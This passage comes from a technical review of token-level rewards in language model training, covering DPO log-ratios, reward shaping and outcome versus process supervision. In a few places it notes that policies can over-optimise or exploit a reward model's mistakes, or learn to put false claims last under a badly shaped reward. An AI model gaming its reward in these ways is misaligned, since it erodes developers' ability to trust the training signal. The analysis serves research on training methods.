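The realistic policy has learned to avoid "Lyon". From other prompts, it has also learned to prefer "was completed" over "opened". Because the log-ratio measures how much training changed a token's probability, whatever the reason, the harmless verb "opened" gets nearly half the penalty of the false city.

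*From r to Q\** uses examples to show that real log-ratios drop at errors. The team trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then edited a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios dropped at both changes and stayed much the same on the other tokens. The paper presents this as an early sign that needs a larger study.

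### Feeding the log-ratio into PPO

*DPO Meets PPO* describes reinforced token optimisation (RTO), which first trains a model on preference pairs with DPO. PPO then trains the policy, using the first model's log-ratio as a reward at every token. RTO outperformed DPO, and it beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 on Arena-Hard, another test in which an AI judge compares open-ended answers. It matched PPO with an eighth of the data and kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off.

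Either of two differences could explain why RTO beats the DPO model that supplies its rewards, even if the log-ratios aren't accurate for individual tokens. The first is the strength of the KL penalty. If PPO used DPO's β for its KL penalty and had no other reward, perfect training would only recover the DPO model. A weaker penalty moves the policy further in the direction DPO moved it. With half the penalty, a response that DPO had made half as likely would become about a quarter as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The second difference is that PPO learns from text generated by the current policy, while DPO learns from a fixed set of responses.

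The log-ratio can also affect how long a policy's responses are. *From r to Q\** shows that on text from the reference model, the average log-ratio is negative wherever the DPO model differs from the reference model. A policy that starts from the reference model therefore loses reward at first, on average, for each token it writes. On text from the DPO model the average is positive, so a policy that comes to resemble that model gains reward by writing more.

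An experiment in the same paper tested how far a search can optimise the implicit reward before the output gets worse. If the DPO model were the best policy, searching for the text with the highest reward, net of KL penalties, would be the same as searching for the text with the highest probability under that model. Keeping the five most probable partial drafts at each step raised the win rate on summaries by 10% to 15% over keeping one. With more than five drafts, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which looks like over-optimisation. PRIME, a later method for reasoning models, updates the log-ratio reward while the policy trains.

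### Sensitivity to wording

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that contrasts with the job offer. In two answers to a school mathematics problem, one preferred and one rejected, log-ratio rewards were large on line breaks and small on decisive amounts such as $7 and $133. The paper attributes this to the log-ratio itself, because a policy can give a wrong token a high probability and dividing by the reference model's probability can produce extreme values.

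Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer more systematic evidence in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They trained ordinary and log-ratio reward models from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so the two types differed only in how they compute the reward. In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, the preferred responses were four handwritten ways of agreeing, and the rejected responses were four ways of disagreeing. Both types learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the team paraphrased the responses, the ordinary reward models still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, but the log-ratio models ranked only about 2% correctly.

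A score of 2% is much worse than guessing, so training must have made the log-ratio models prefer the paraphrased disagreements. This happens because the probabilities at any position add up to 1. When training raises one token's probability, others must fall, and the most likely alternatives are often good ones. Suppose the reference model gives "Paris" 0.80 and "central", as in "central Paris", 0.10. If training on the Paris answer raises "Paris" to 0.95 and lowers "central" to 0.03, then "central" gets a reward of −0.60 at a β of 0.5, though it is just as correct. The best policy would have raised both by the same factor. An ordinary reward model instead scores its internal state after processing the text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar states.

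Razin and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified case in which each response is one token and training doesn't change the model's internal states. On pairs of tokens that never occurred in training, the log-ratio model stays at 50% accuracy however long it trains. An ordinary reward model can do better if the internal states are well organised.

On realistic data, the differences were smaller and didn't always favour the ordinary reward model. The table shows average accuracy in percent for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

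| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The log-ratio did ten points better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't settle why. The two types therefore differ in more than their sensitivity to wording, and defenders of the log-ratio can point to subjects where it generalises better.

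These tests compare whole responses, and a model that ranks responses badly could still penalize the right tokens within each one. But the sensitivity to wording arises at individual tokens, as the "central" example shows. This sensitivity matters for methods such as RTO because the policy keeps writing sentences that were not in the preference data.

The same experiments weaken the two explanations that Chen and colleagues give, at least for whole-response scores. Leaving out the reference model did not close the gap. A log-ratio model also learned to recognise, with 99.3% accuracy, a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start, though it never managed to write one. This shows that a model that both writes and judges can be a good judge of things it can't write.

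### Do the credited tokens settle down?

Before DPO training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. The early log-ratios are bound to be noisy. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) tracked log-ratios through training and found that the set of tokens with the largest absolute log-ratios changed considerably between early and late stages.

Their exact figure comes from a separate run of their own method, which computes each token's credit from the size of its log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top 20% by credit early in training were still in the top 20% at the end. Two random selections of that size would share 20% on average, so the early ranking predicted the final one only somewhat better than chance.

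Zhao and colleagues take this as a reply to the line-break example. They think the noise is limited to early training, since the ranking stabilizes as training continues. That is plausible for some of the noise. But the similarity to the final ranking has to reach 100% at the end, because the final ranking is then being compared with itself, and a ranking can stabilize whether it picks out line breaks or errors.

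Their method, Se-DPO, multiplies each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by its credit and recomputes the credits at every step. The credits average 1 over a response. A short derivation motivates them. If each log-ratio is the true token reward plus independent noise, the weights that keep the total signal fixed and minimise the noise are

weight ∝ size of the true reward / variance of the noise

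The true reward is unknown, so Se-DPO uses the log-ratio instead, and a token whose probability has moved a lot is allowed to move further. That helps with "Lyon", but "opened" in the table of invented probabilities would probably be allowed to move further too. A small network learns the final formula because the simple ratio becomes unstable where the reference model is nearly certain.

With Llama-3-8B and one set of preference labels, Se-DPO raised the win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.2% to 43.3% on Arena-Hard. With fixed credits, the win rates were only 41.2% and 38.3%, so most of the gain came from updating the credits. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the score fell from 8.2 with DPO to 6.9 with Se-DPO, below the 7.9 the model had before either method. A smaller model improved on all three tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the split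 into log-ratios isn't the only possible one and treat it as a convention that works in practice.

In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) interpret the same number in almost the opposite way. They treat a positive log-ratio in a rejected response as a sign of risk, because training has made the token more likely when it presumably should have made it less likely. Their method adds a penalty for tokens whose risk is well above the response's median. In the Lyon answer with the invented probabilities, "1889" would be the only token with any risk, even though the date is correct. RTO would give the same token a small bonus. Ji and Wan report a 10.6% relative improvement over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

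### A separate model that scores tokens

Chen and colleagues respond to the problems of the log-ratio by training a model that only scores tokens and doesn't write. Their model, Q-RM, reads the text up to and including a token and outputs an unrestricted number Z for it. It learns from ordinary preference pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β × (mean Z over A − mean Z over B) − γ)))

where γ is a fixed offset, for example 2. Apart from the constants, this is the formula that Xu and colleagues used for edited pairs, with the average token score in place of the response's score.

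The derivation starts from a model that turns Z into probabilities over all possible next tokens. Its log-probabilities would be advantages, by the same argument as for DPO. Computing them would require a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so Chen and colleagues drop the normalising term. They justify this by assuming the best scorer is almost certain about each token, which makes the term close to zero. They also use a constant, γ, in place of an offset that varies from pair to pair.

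This simplification removes the requirement that probabilities at each position add up to 1, which in principle determines how log-ratios split the reward among tokens. Without it, a Q-RM that placed the whole difference between two answers on their last tokens would fit the preferences just as well as one that placed it on "Paris" and "Lyon". Chen and colleagues prove that the Z of the ideal scorer matches the expected future reward after subtracting averages, but the loss they train on doesn't force Z to be that function. If Q-RM places the difference on the right tokens, that is because of how networks generalise. In their example it does well, giving high scores to correct numbers and a low score to the false "$135".

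In training, the scores are rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and each token's weight is based directly on its score. As in BALTO, the scores aren't added up into returns. On mathematics tests, PPO with Q-RM had a first-attempt success rate 5.85 percentage points higher than PPO with a whole-response reward model, and 4.56 points higher than PPO with a process reward model. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, the gains over the same two baselines were 4.70 and 5.73 points.

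Chen and colleagues also report that training with Q-RM converged 12 times faster than with a whole-response reward on GSM8K, and 11 times faster than with step rewards on MATH, a harder set of problems. Both speedups are measured in training steps, not computing time. In the configuration with the best results over 16 attempts, the reward model had 70 billion parameters and the policy had 3 billion, so running the reward model would take a large share of the computation.

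The whole-response reward model was sometimes more accurate than Q-RM on preference pairs, but policies trained with Q-RM were better. This is evidence against choosing reward models by their accuracy on preference pairs.

### Contrasting two prompts

*T-REG* (2024) needs only one model to score tokens. The reference model reads the response after a prompt that asks it to improve the answer, and again after a prompt that asks it to make the answer worse. The token reward is

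reward = sigmoid(log p(token | better) − log p(token | worse)) − 0.5

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This simplifies to the first probability's share of the two, minus one half. If "Lyon" has a probability of 0.01 under the "better" prompt and 0.04 under the "worse" one, its share is 0.2 and its reward −0.3. A line break that is equally likely under both prompts gets zero. No reward can go beyond ±0.5, which avoids the extreme values that Chen and colleagues object to.

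*T-REG* uses these rewards to regularise DPO rather than as a reward for PPO. The method relies on the model's ability to distinguish better responses from worse ones. If the reference model places the tower in Lyon, the "better" prompt may well make "Lyon" more likely. In a comparison by Ji and Wan, T-REG scored 0.25 points lower on MT-Bench than their own method, which scored 7.73.

### Probabilities from another model

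A second model can also supply the reward on its own. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards each token with its log-probability under a different language model, the verifier. If the verifier gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.001 and "opened" 0.2, the rewards are −6.9 and −1.6. The method uses no preference labels and trains no reward model. When the two models tokenize text differently, it matches their tokens by the characters they cover.

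Gorbett and Shirazi trained policies of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model as the verifier. AI judges preferred the trained policies to their starting models in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. To see how much of the gain came from the verifier's knowledge, they trained one policy with several different verifiers. With the best verifier, the policy won 70.0% of comparisons with its starting model. With a verifier that had random weights, it still won 55.8%, so some of the gain had nothing to do with the quality of the text. The paper also describes one policy as matching a DPO version of the same model, though the policy won only 44.0% of comparisons between the two.

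The reward measures how predictable a token is to the verifier, which isn't the same as how good it is. An accurate word loses reward if it is unusual, and a common misconception gains some. In one of the paper's sample answers, the trained policy replies "No" when asked whether Facebook had changed its name, but then gives the new name.

The group comparison is another complication because it compares each token's reward with those at the same position in other responses. Once two responses diverge, their tenth tokens may be unrelated, so "1889" could look good or bad depending on which tokens happen to be tenth in the other responses.

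Maximising another model's log-probability also pushes the policy towards that model's single most probable text, because

average log p(verifier) = −(KL distance from policy to verifier) − (entropy of policy)

where the entropy measures how varied the policy's output is. On-policy distillation avoids the pressure against variety. The policy writes a response, a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the policy towards them. As a token reward, this amounts to

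reward = log p(teacher) − log p(policy)

whose average is minus the KL distance to the teacher. If the teacher gives "Lyon" 0.001 where the policy gave it 0.05, the reward is −3.9. "Opened", at 0.2 and 0.3, gets −0.4. A perfect student gets zero everywhere, including on the teacher's mistakes.

The teacher can be the same model given more information, such as the correct solution. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, this self-distillation did worse than GRPO on database queries with a 3-billion-parameter model (59.0% correct against 65.4%) and slightly better with a 7-billion-parameter model (71.5% against 70.9%).

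### Replaying a response with and without the verifier's information

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* uses such extra information only to estimate the relevance scores on which its token weights are based. Its method, MRTPO, trains with several automatic checks, such as whether a database query runs and whether it returns the right result. For each check, MRTPO runs the policy on its own response twice, with different prompts. The first prompt includes the information that every check relies on, such as an error message or the correct query. The second omits the information for the check being considered. If the policy's predictions at a token differ between the two runs, MRTPO treats the token as relevant to that check.

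In the paper's example, a query reads from a table called "telefone", which doesn't exist. Removing the error message changes the predictions mostly at that name, so most of the penalty goes there. The check determines whether a token gets credit or blame, and the replay determines only how much. A poor prediction therefore can't turn a penalty into a bonus, as it can with log-ratio rewards.

MRTPO measures relevance with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common. It compares the probabilities of all the candidate tokens at a position, not just the one that the policy wrote. If telling the policy the correct city lowers "Lyon" from 0.05 to 0.001 and raises "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.999, the distance is only 0.15, because "Paris" was already much more likely and the policy sampled "Lyon" by chance. If the probability of "Lyon"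 had instead fallen from nearly 1 to 0.001, the distance would be close to 1. A token's weight depends only on the ratio of its distance to the response's average, though, so "Lyon" would still receive a large weight in the first case if the predictions at other positions changed little.

With MRTPO, 7-billion-parameter models answered 73.2% of database questions correctly, compared with 71.6% when the same rewards were spread evenly over each response. For 3-billion-parameter models, the figures were 68.6% and 67.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with evenly spread rewards. The average gains on following instructions were 0.7 and 1.2 points. The replay needs no extra model, but someone must be able to write the information used by each check into a prompt. An instruction such as "Don't be condescending" is easy to put in a prompt but would be harder to check automatically.

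### Masking unsafe tokens

The same kind of contrast can select training data without assigning any reward. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, address the loss of safety that can occur when developers train an already aligned model on their own examples. Their method, TOSS, trains one reference model on harmful responses and another on good examples of the task. Each token in the developers' data then gets the score

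score = log p(harmful model) − log p(useful model)

TOSS removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring response tokens from the training loss. These tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model doesn't learn to write them.

Before designing TOSS, Li and colleagues found that training on such data causes the largest changes in safety in the first few tokens of a response, where the model switches from refusing to agreeing to help. Masking the first five tokens of every response made the model safer but worse at its task, because those tokens also carry useful information. Some later tokens, including harmless-looking ones, also shifted in the unsafe direction. The researchers report that TOSS improved both safety and task performance compared with a method that discards whole examples.

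The score measures association with harmful text, so a word such as "crime" could score high even in a sentence that warns against it. This kind of mistake does less harm with masking than with a token reward, because if TOSS masks a good token, the model misses one chance to learn it, whereas a negative reward would train the model to avoid it.

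## What can be proved about token and whole-response rewards

Most experiments with token rewards change the data, the reward and the algorithm together, so they rarely show what placing a reward at individual tokens does by itself. Proofs can isolate that effect, but their assumptions hold only partly in real training.

### Why one score can be enough

He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that a score for the whole response can produce the same average update as the token rewards that add up to it, even if those rewards are unknown. Suppose a response has T tokens with true rewards r₁ to r_T, whose sum is the score R. Standard reinforcement learning weights token t by its return, r_t + … + r_T. An algorithm that copies the score to every token uses R instead. The difference is r₁ + … + r_(t−1), the reward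 earned before token t.

On average, this earlier reward has no effect. Once the text before token t is fixed, the earlier reward is a fixed number c, whichever token comes next. Its average contribution to the update, over all possible next tokens, is

sum of p(token) × c × gradient of log p(token) = c × gradient of (sum of p(token)) = c × gradient of 1 = 0

because p times the gradient of log p is the gradient of p, and the probabilities always add up to 1.

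Suppose the policy follows "The Eiffel Tower, in" with "Lyon" 5% of the time and "Paris" 95% of the time. If both words get the same weight c, writing "Lyon" changes the raw score of "Lyon" by 0.95c, and writing "Paris" changes it by −0.05c. The average change is 0.05 × 0.95c − 0.95 × 0.05c = 0.

The proof assumes that each token reward depends only on the prompt and the text up to and including that token, that the rewards add up to the score, and that the responses come from the current policy. GRPO departs from the theorem in one respect: it divides by each group's standard deviation. He and colleagues compare this to a change in the learning rate, but the standard deviation differs between prompts, so the division also changes how much each prompt counts.

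He and colleagues extend the result to algorithms with a value function, such as PPO. PPO mixes the observed reward with its value function's predictions, in proportions set by a parameter λ. With λ at 1, PPO uses the whole score and differs from GRPO only in the baseline it subtracts. With λ at the usual 0.9 to 0.95, errors in the value function bias the update, which He and colleagues acknowledge happens early in training. The token at which a reward arrives then matters, so token rewards could still help PPO while its value function is poor.

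### Right on average, but noisy

An unbiased update is correct on average, but the noise may take many responses to average out. Suppose a response makes 100 independent factual claims, the policy gets each one right half the time, and each claim earns +1 if true and −1 if false. The weight on a claim should reflect only that claim's own reward, so anything the other 99 claims add is noise. The table shows the variance of this noise.

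| Weight on the claim | First claim | 50th claim | Last claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Return from token rewards | 99 | 50 | 0 |
| Change in an exact value function | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the whole-response score would take about 99 responses to the same prompt to reduce the noise on one claim to the size of the signal. Summing token rewards into returns removes only the noise from earlier claims, which is about half the noise on average. Using the token rewards directly as weights, as BALTO does, would remove all the noise in this example, but only because no claim affects a later one.

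To reduce the noise, He and colleagues recommend subtracting the average score of all responses that begin with the same text. GRPO's group average estimates this baseline for the first token only, because the sampled responses share just the prompt. The researchers propose TRePO, an algorithm that samples new continuations from selected positions in a response and interpolates between them. They predict that updates will be smoother with TRePO and PPO than with GRPO, but they have not yet tested TRePO.

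### Rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Developers of reinforcement learning have long added extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. It can go wrong. In one experiment from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect them forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such failures. They proved that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

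extra reward = Φ(state after the action) − Φ(state before it)

where Φ, called the potential, can be any function of the state. (This version leaves out discounting.) An agent that rides in a loop ends where it started, so its extra rewards cancel.

For a language model, the state is the text so far. If Φ is 0 for every finished response, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for all responses to a prompt, so the ranking of the responses doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer knows certain things about how the environment behaves.

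RED, which rewards each token with the change in the reward model's score, fits this form when the original reward gives the whole score at the last token and Φ is the reward model's score for any unfinished text. Each token before the last then earns the change in score, and the last token earns the final score minus the score just before it, exactly as in RED.

Adding up RED's rewards from token t onwards gives

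return = score of the whole response − score of the text before token t

With the partial scores invented earlier for the Lyon answer, the returns are −1 for each token before "Lyon", −1.1 for "Lyon", −0.6 for the comma and "opened", and −0.3 for "in" and "1889". Each return is still the whole score minus a number that depends only on earlier text. By the same argument as before, subtracting such a number doesn't change the average update, so RED's partial scores act as a baseline and can change only the noise in the update.

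Subtracting a partial score from the final score reduces the noise only if the partial score predicts the final score well enough. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the subtraction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), which is a reduction only if ρ is above 0.5. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports correlations of 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third, which correspond to reductions of 2% and 94%. But these correlations come from responses to different prompts, and a group average already removes differences between prompts, so the benefit is probably smaller.

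Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but starts with the potential built into its value estimates. His proof covers several classic algorithms, but not PPO. By analogy, RED may give PPO something like a better initial value function, which would explain faster learning towards the same goal.

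The result also applies to methods other than RED. In text generation, any token rewards that depend only on the text so far and add up to the whole score are potential-based. The potential of an unfinished text is the sum of its token rewards so far. Splitting the score in this way therefore cannot change which policy is best.

This guarantee holds only if the algorithm uses returns as the weights for tokens. Suppose an answer can begin with "Unfortunately", which lowers the partial score from 0 to −0.2 but leads to an honest answer that scores +1, or with "Certainly", which raises the partial score to +0.3 but leads to an invented answer that scores 0. If the algorithm uses the changes in score directly as weights, it favours "Certainly". With returns, "Unfortunately" gets +1 and "Certainly" gets 0.

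### Advantages make safe rewards, values do not

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, apply a similar argument to step rewards that developers estimate by sampling continuations from the middle of a response. The continuations can estimate a step's Q-value, which is the expected score after the step, or its advantage, which is the Q-value minus the expected score before the step.

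Using the advantages of any fixed policy as rewards preserves the best policy, because on average they add up to the score minus a constant over a whole response. Using Q-values as rewards may not preserve it. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy that maximises the sum of Q-values falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward.

The Lyon answer shows why. Suppose the policy names the wrong city 5% of the time, so the Q-value is −0.05 before the city and −1 from "Lyon" onwards. In "The Eiffel Tower, in Lyon, opened in 1889", five tokens get −0.05 and five get −1, totalling −5.25. In "Opened in 1889, the Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon", nine tokens get −0.05 and the last gets −1, totalling −1.45. Both sentences contain the same error, but a policy trained to maximise this total would learn to put false claims last.

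Although adding Q-values together is a mistake, a Q-value is a correct weight on a token's log-probability. It differs from the advantage only by the value before the token, which depends only on earlier text.

### Shares that depend on later tokens

Rewards based on attention weights or Shapley values violate the condition that a token's reward must depend only on the text so far. Under ABC, the attention on the first token of a response can change when the policy picks a different last token. The rewards earned before a token are then not fixed when the policy picks that token, so leaving them out of its return can bias the update.

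Suppose a reward model scores two-token film reviews, and the policy always starts with "not" and finishes with either "bad" or "good". The reward model gives "not bad" a score of 1.0 and "not good" 0.5. Alone, "not" scores 0, "bad" −1 and "good" +1. The reward model puts 30% of its attention on "bad" in "not bad" and 80% on "good" in "not good". The second token is the last, so its return is its own reward.

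| Review | Whole score | RED, second token | ABC, second token | SCAR, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| not good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The whole-response score and RED both favour "not bad". ABC and SCAR favour "not good", so training would move the policy towards the review with the lower score. ABC does so because it gives "not" most of the credit that "bad" earned. SCAR's share for the second token is the average of its effect after "not" and its score alone. For "good", these are 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.75. A value function wouldn't help, because it would subtract the same prediction from both returns.

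Chan and colleagues present ABC as a form of potential-based shaping, and Cao and colleagues argue that SCAR preserves the best policy. Neither method changes the total reward, so the policy with the highest expected total stays the same. But an update based on returns leads towards that policy only if later tokens can't affect earlier rewards. He and colleagues also discuss ABC, but their theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that rewards depend only on earlier text. Adding the earlier shares back into each token's weight would remove the bias, but every token would then receive the whole score again.

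The example shows that the bias can reverse an update, but it doesn't show that this happens often. ABC and SCAR raised the reward model's score in most of their experiments, which would be unlikely if they usually pushed the policy in the wrong direction.

BALTO has a related weakness. It gives a supported token a positive weight only if the answer contains an error. Suppose one true opening sentence often leads to a false claim later, and another never does. BALTO reinforces the tokens of the first opening each time the error occurs, but never reinforces those of the second. The effect should fade as the false claims become rare, and BALTO's policies did become more faithful overall.

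### What preferences cannot settle

Potentials also show that preferences between whole responses reveal little about individual tokens. Suppose a set of token rewards explains people's choices. If we assign any number to each unfinished text as its potential, and add to each token's reward the change in potential that token causes, the total for each response stays the same apart from a constant for each prompt. The new rewards predict every preference equally well, so even unlimited comparisons can't show which set is right.

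The differences between these sets of token rewards need not matter for training, because all the sets give the same advantages when those are computed exactly. But they matter when an algorithm uses the token rewards directly as weights, or when a developer reads them as an explanation of what went wrong.

A developer who wants to know what a token caused therefore needs a different kind of evidence. Zhang gives two propositions about when such evidence is sufficient. According to the first, comparing continuations from a token with continuations from a replacement gives an unbiased estimate of the token's causal contribution, provided that both branches start from the same restored state and use the same policy for the rest of the text, the same scoring and the same kind of randomness.

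Restoring the state is hard because feeding the same text back into a model may not reproduce its exact internal state, and it doesn't restore a web page or file that the model has changed. Zhang recommends running identical branches several times to measure how much they differ by chance.

The second proposition concerns developers who have only a log of past text, actions and rewards. Imagine a clerk who answers "yes" or "no" after looking at a customer's account, which the log doesn't record. Half the accounts call for "yes", the clerk always gives the answer that fits, and every customer is satisfied. The log can't show what would have happened if the clerk had given the other answer:

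| What the log leaves open | Satisfaction after the wrong "no" | Satisfaction after the wrong "yes" | Average benefit of "yes" over "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "no" annoys customers, wrong "yes" does not | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong "yes" annoys customers, wrong "no" does not | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Both possibilities produce the same log, so no method can determine from the log whether "yes" helps or hurts on average, even with more data.

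This is a serious problem for agents that use tools and for text by human writers, who may know things the text doesn't reveal. It is less serious when a policy writes a response by itself, because the text then contains nearly everything that influenced the next token, and the policy picks that token at random with known probabilities. The main difficulty here is the computation needed to measure credit, rather than whether credit can be identified at all.

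### Does step-by-step supervision need less data?

Outcome supervision gives a whole attempt a single label, while process supervision labels its steps separately. Jia and colleagues argue that when a policy learns from a fixed set of past attempts, outcome supervision doesn't need far more data than process supervision, contrary to what many assumed.

Their method fits a reward model for individual steps so that its predictions add up to the observed totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any ordinary algorithm on the result. For attempts of H steps with totals between 0 and 1, the error in predicting a policy's average reward is at most proportional to

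H^1.5 × √(C / n)

apart from a factor that depends on how many reward models are under consideration. Here n is the number of attempts. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio between the new policy's probability of reaching some state and taking some action there, and the same probability in the data.

It's surprising that this works, because a reward model could overrate one step, underrate another by the same amount, and still match every total. But if many routes lead to the same state, the attempts in the data combine different beginnings with different endings, and such errors can't cancel in all of them. Jia and colleagues use this to bound the error for the new policy.

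The argument is much weaker for tokens, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO. If the state is the whole text so far, only one sequence of tokens leads to it, and C becomes roughly the largest ratio between a whole response's probabilities under the new and old policies. Suppose the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to write each token of some response. C is then at least 1.1^100, or about 14,000, for 100 tokens, and about 5 × 10^20 for 500. Standard guarantees for process supervision contain the same ratio, so the comparison still holds, but neither guarantee is useful for long responses. Neural networks treat similar texts alike, so they may need much less data than this worst case. The bound also applies to a policy's average reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the reward model penalizes the right token.

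Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more precisely how many attempts outcome supervision requires. With a reward between 0 and 1 at each of H steps and good coverage, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best total. The known lower bound for process supervision is H³/ε², so for 100 steps, outcome supervision may need about 100 times as many attempts. But each attempt with process supervision has 100 labels instead of one, so the number of labels could be about the same. Preferences between whole attempts give the same dependence on H, with an extra factor that Jia and colleagues find can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. If one answer is much better than the other, it wins nearly every time, so the labels provide little information about how much better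 it is.

The comparison changes when an attempt succeeds only if every step does. Ren and Xie prove that outcome supervision can then require on the order of 2^H attempts for a task with H steps. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two choices, only one is right, and the data come from random guessing. About one attempt in a million succeeds, and the failures don't show which steps were wrong. Labels on the steps would reveal the right choices after a few attempts. A policy that already gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of its attempts. The need for exponentially many attempts therefore applies to tasks that the policy can hardly do yet.

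As *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out, outcome labels can show whether a step was correct only if correct and incorrect steps lead to different outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result about models that write out their reasoning before judging a solution. If such a model predicts uncertain outcomes accurately, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, its reasoning must contain information about the steps. Factual answers fit the second condition well if one false claim makes the whole answer wrong, but mathematics fits it less well because a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right result.

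Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that collect new data as they learn, as in PPO and GRPO. They show that outcome supervision is again efficient under suitable coverage conditions. But they also construct a two-step problem with many unknown reward parameters, where the attempts needed grow exponentially with the number of parameters under outcome supervision and roughly with its square under process supervision. They show too that fitting a reward model first and then using it to explore can fail completely, because if the model is wrong about some region, the policy may never collect the data there that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together as new data arrive.

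### New information and old scores

A method that only divides a reward model's score among tokens can't correct that score. If the split depends only on earlier text and the algorithm uses returns, the best policy stays the same and still reflects the reward model's mistakes. Any improvement must come from less noise or faster learning. The policy may also learn to exploit those mistakes sooner, as one of RED's experiments suggested.

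A critic with new information can change the goal of training. BALTO's evaluator has access to the source document, so it can penalize "Lyon" even if a reward model trained on preferences would have given the sentence a high score. Whether this makes the policy better or worse depends on whether the critic is right.

However, new information doesn't have to be given to the policy as token rewards. He and colleagues point out that a developer can add up a critic's token scores and give the policy the sum at the end. By their theorem, the average update is the same as with separate rewards and returns, provided that each score depends only on earlier text. They suspect that much of the gain from critics like those of Wu and colleagues and *TLCR* comes from scoring the whole response better, rather than from where the rewards are placed, and they call for experiments to test this. The results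 of Xu and colleagues are consistent with this, since nearly all of their gain came from the edited data.

By the same reasoning, a final score that counts the correct steps in the 20-step task would keep the data needed from growing exponentially, although it wouldn't show which steps were correct. The pass-or-fail label requires so much data because it treats an attempt with one mistake like an attempt with twenty. But in Chen and colleagues' two-step problem, separate rewards exponentially reduce the data needed even though the outcome is already the sum of the step rewards. Adding up a critic's scores before training therefore preserves the goal, but it can discard information that the policy needs to learn efficiently.

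## Tests of whether the scores fall on the right tokens

Even with random noise in its token rewards, RED beat ordinary PPO, so better training results don't show that the rewards fall on the right tokens. To test the placement directly, researchers have compared the scores with marks that people made on the same text, the effect of replacing a token, and the effect of leaving tokens out of training.

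### How far annotators agree

Comparing a critic with human marks makes sense only if people mark the same words. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and six language models marked errors in short reports that models had written from data about weather, phones and football, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. Seven of the researchers, who had developed the guidelines themselves, first marked the same 12 reports. Their average agreement was an F1 of only 0.44.

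F1 combines precision, the share of marked text that belongs to a real error, with recall, the share of the real errors that the marks cover:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When researchers compare two annotators, they treat the errors one annotator marked as the reference. Kasner and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping characters, but none if the annotators assigned the error to different categories.

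Annotators who notice the same error can still have a low F1 because they mark different amounts of text. Suppose three annotators notice the same mistake in the Lyon answer, but one marks "Lyon", another marks "in Lyon" and the third marks "The Eiffel Tower, in Lyon". "Lyon" covers four of the seven characters in "in Lyon", which gives an F1 of 0.73, and four of the 25 characters in the longest mark, which gives 0.28. A critic that learned from the third annotator would penalize "Eiffel".

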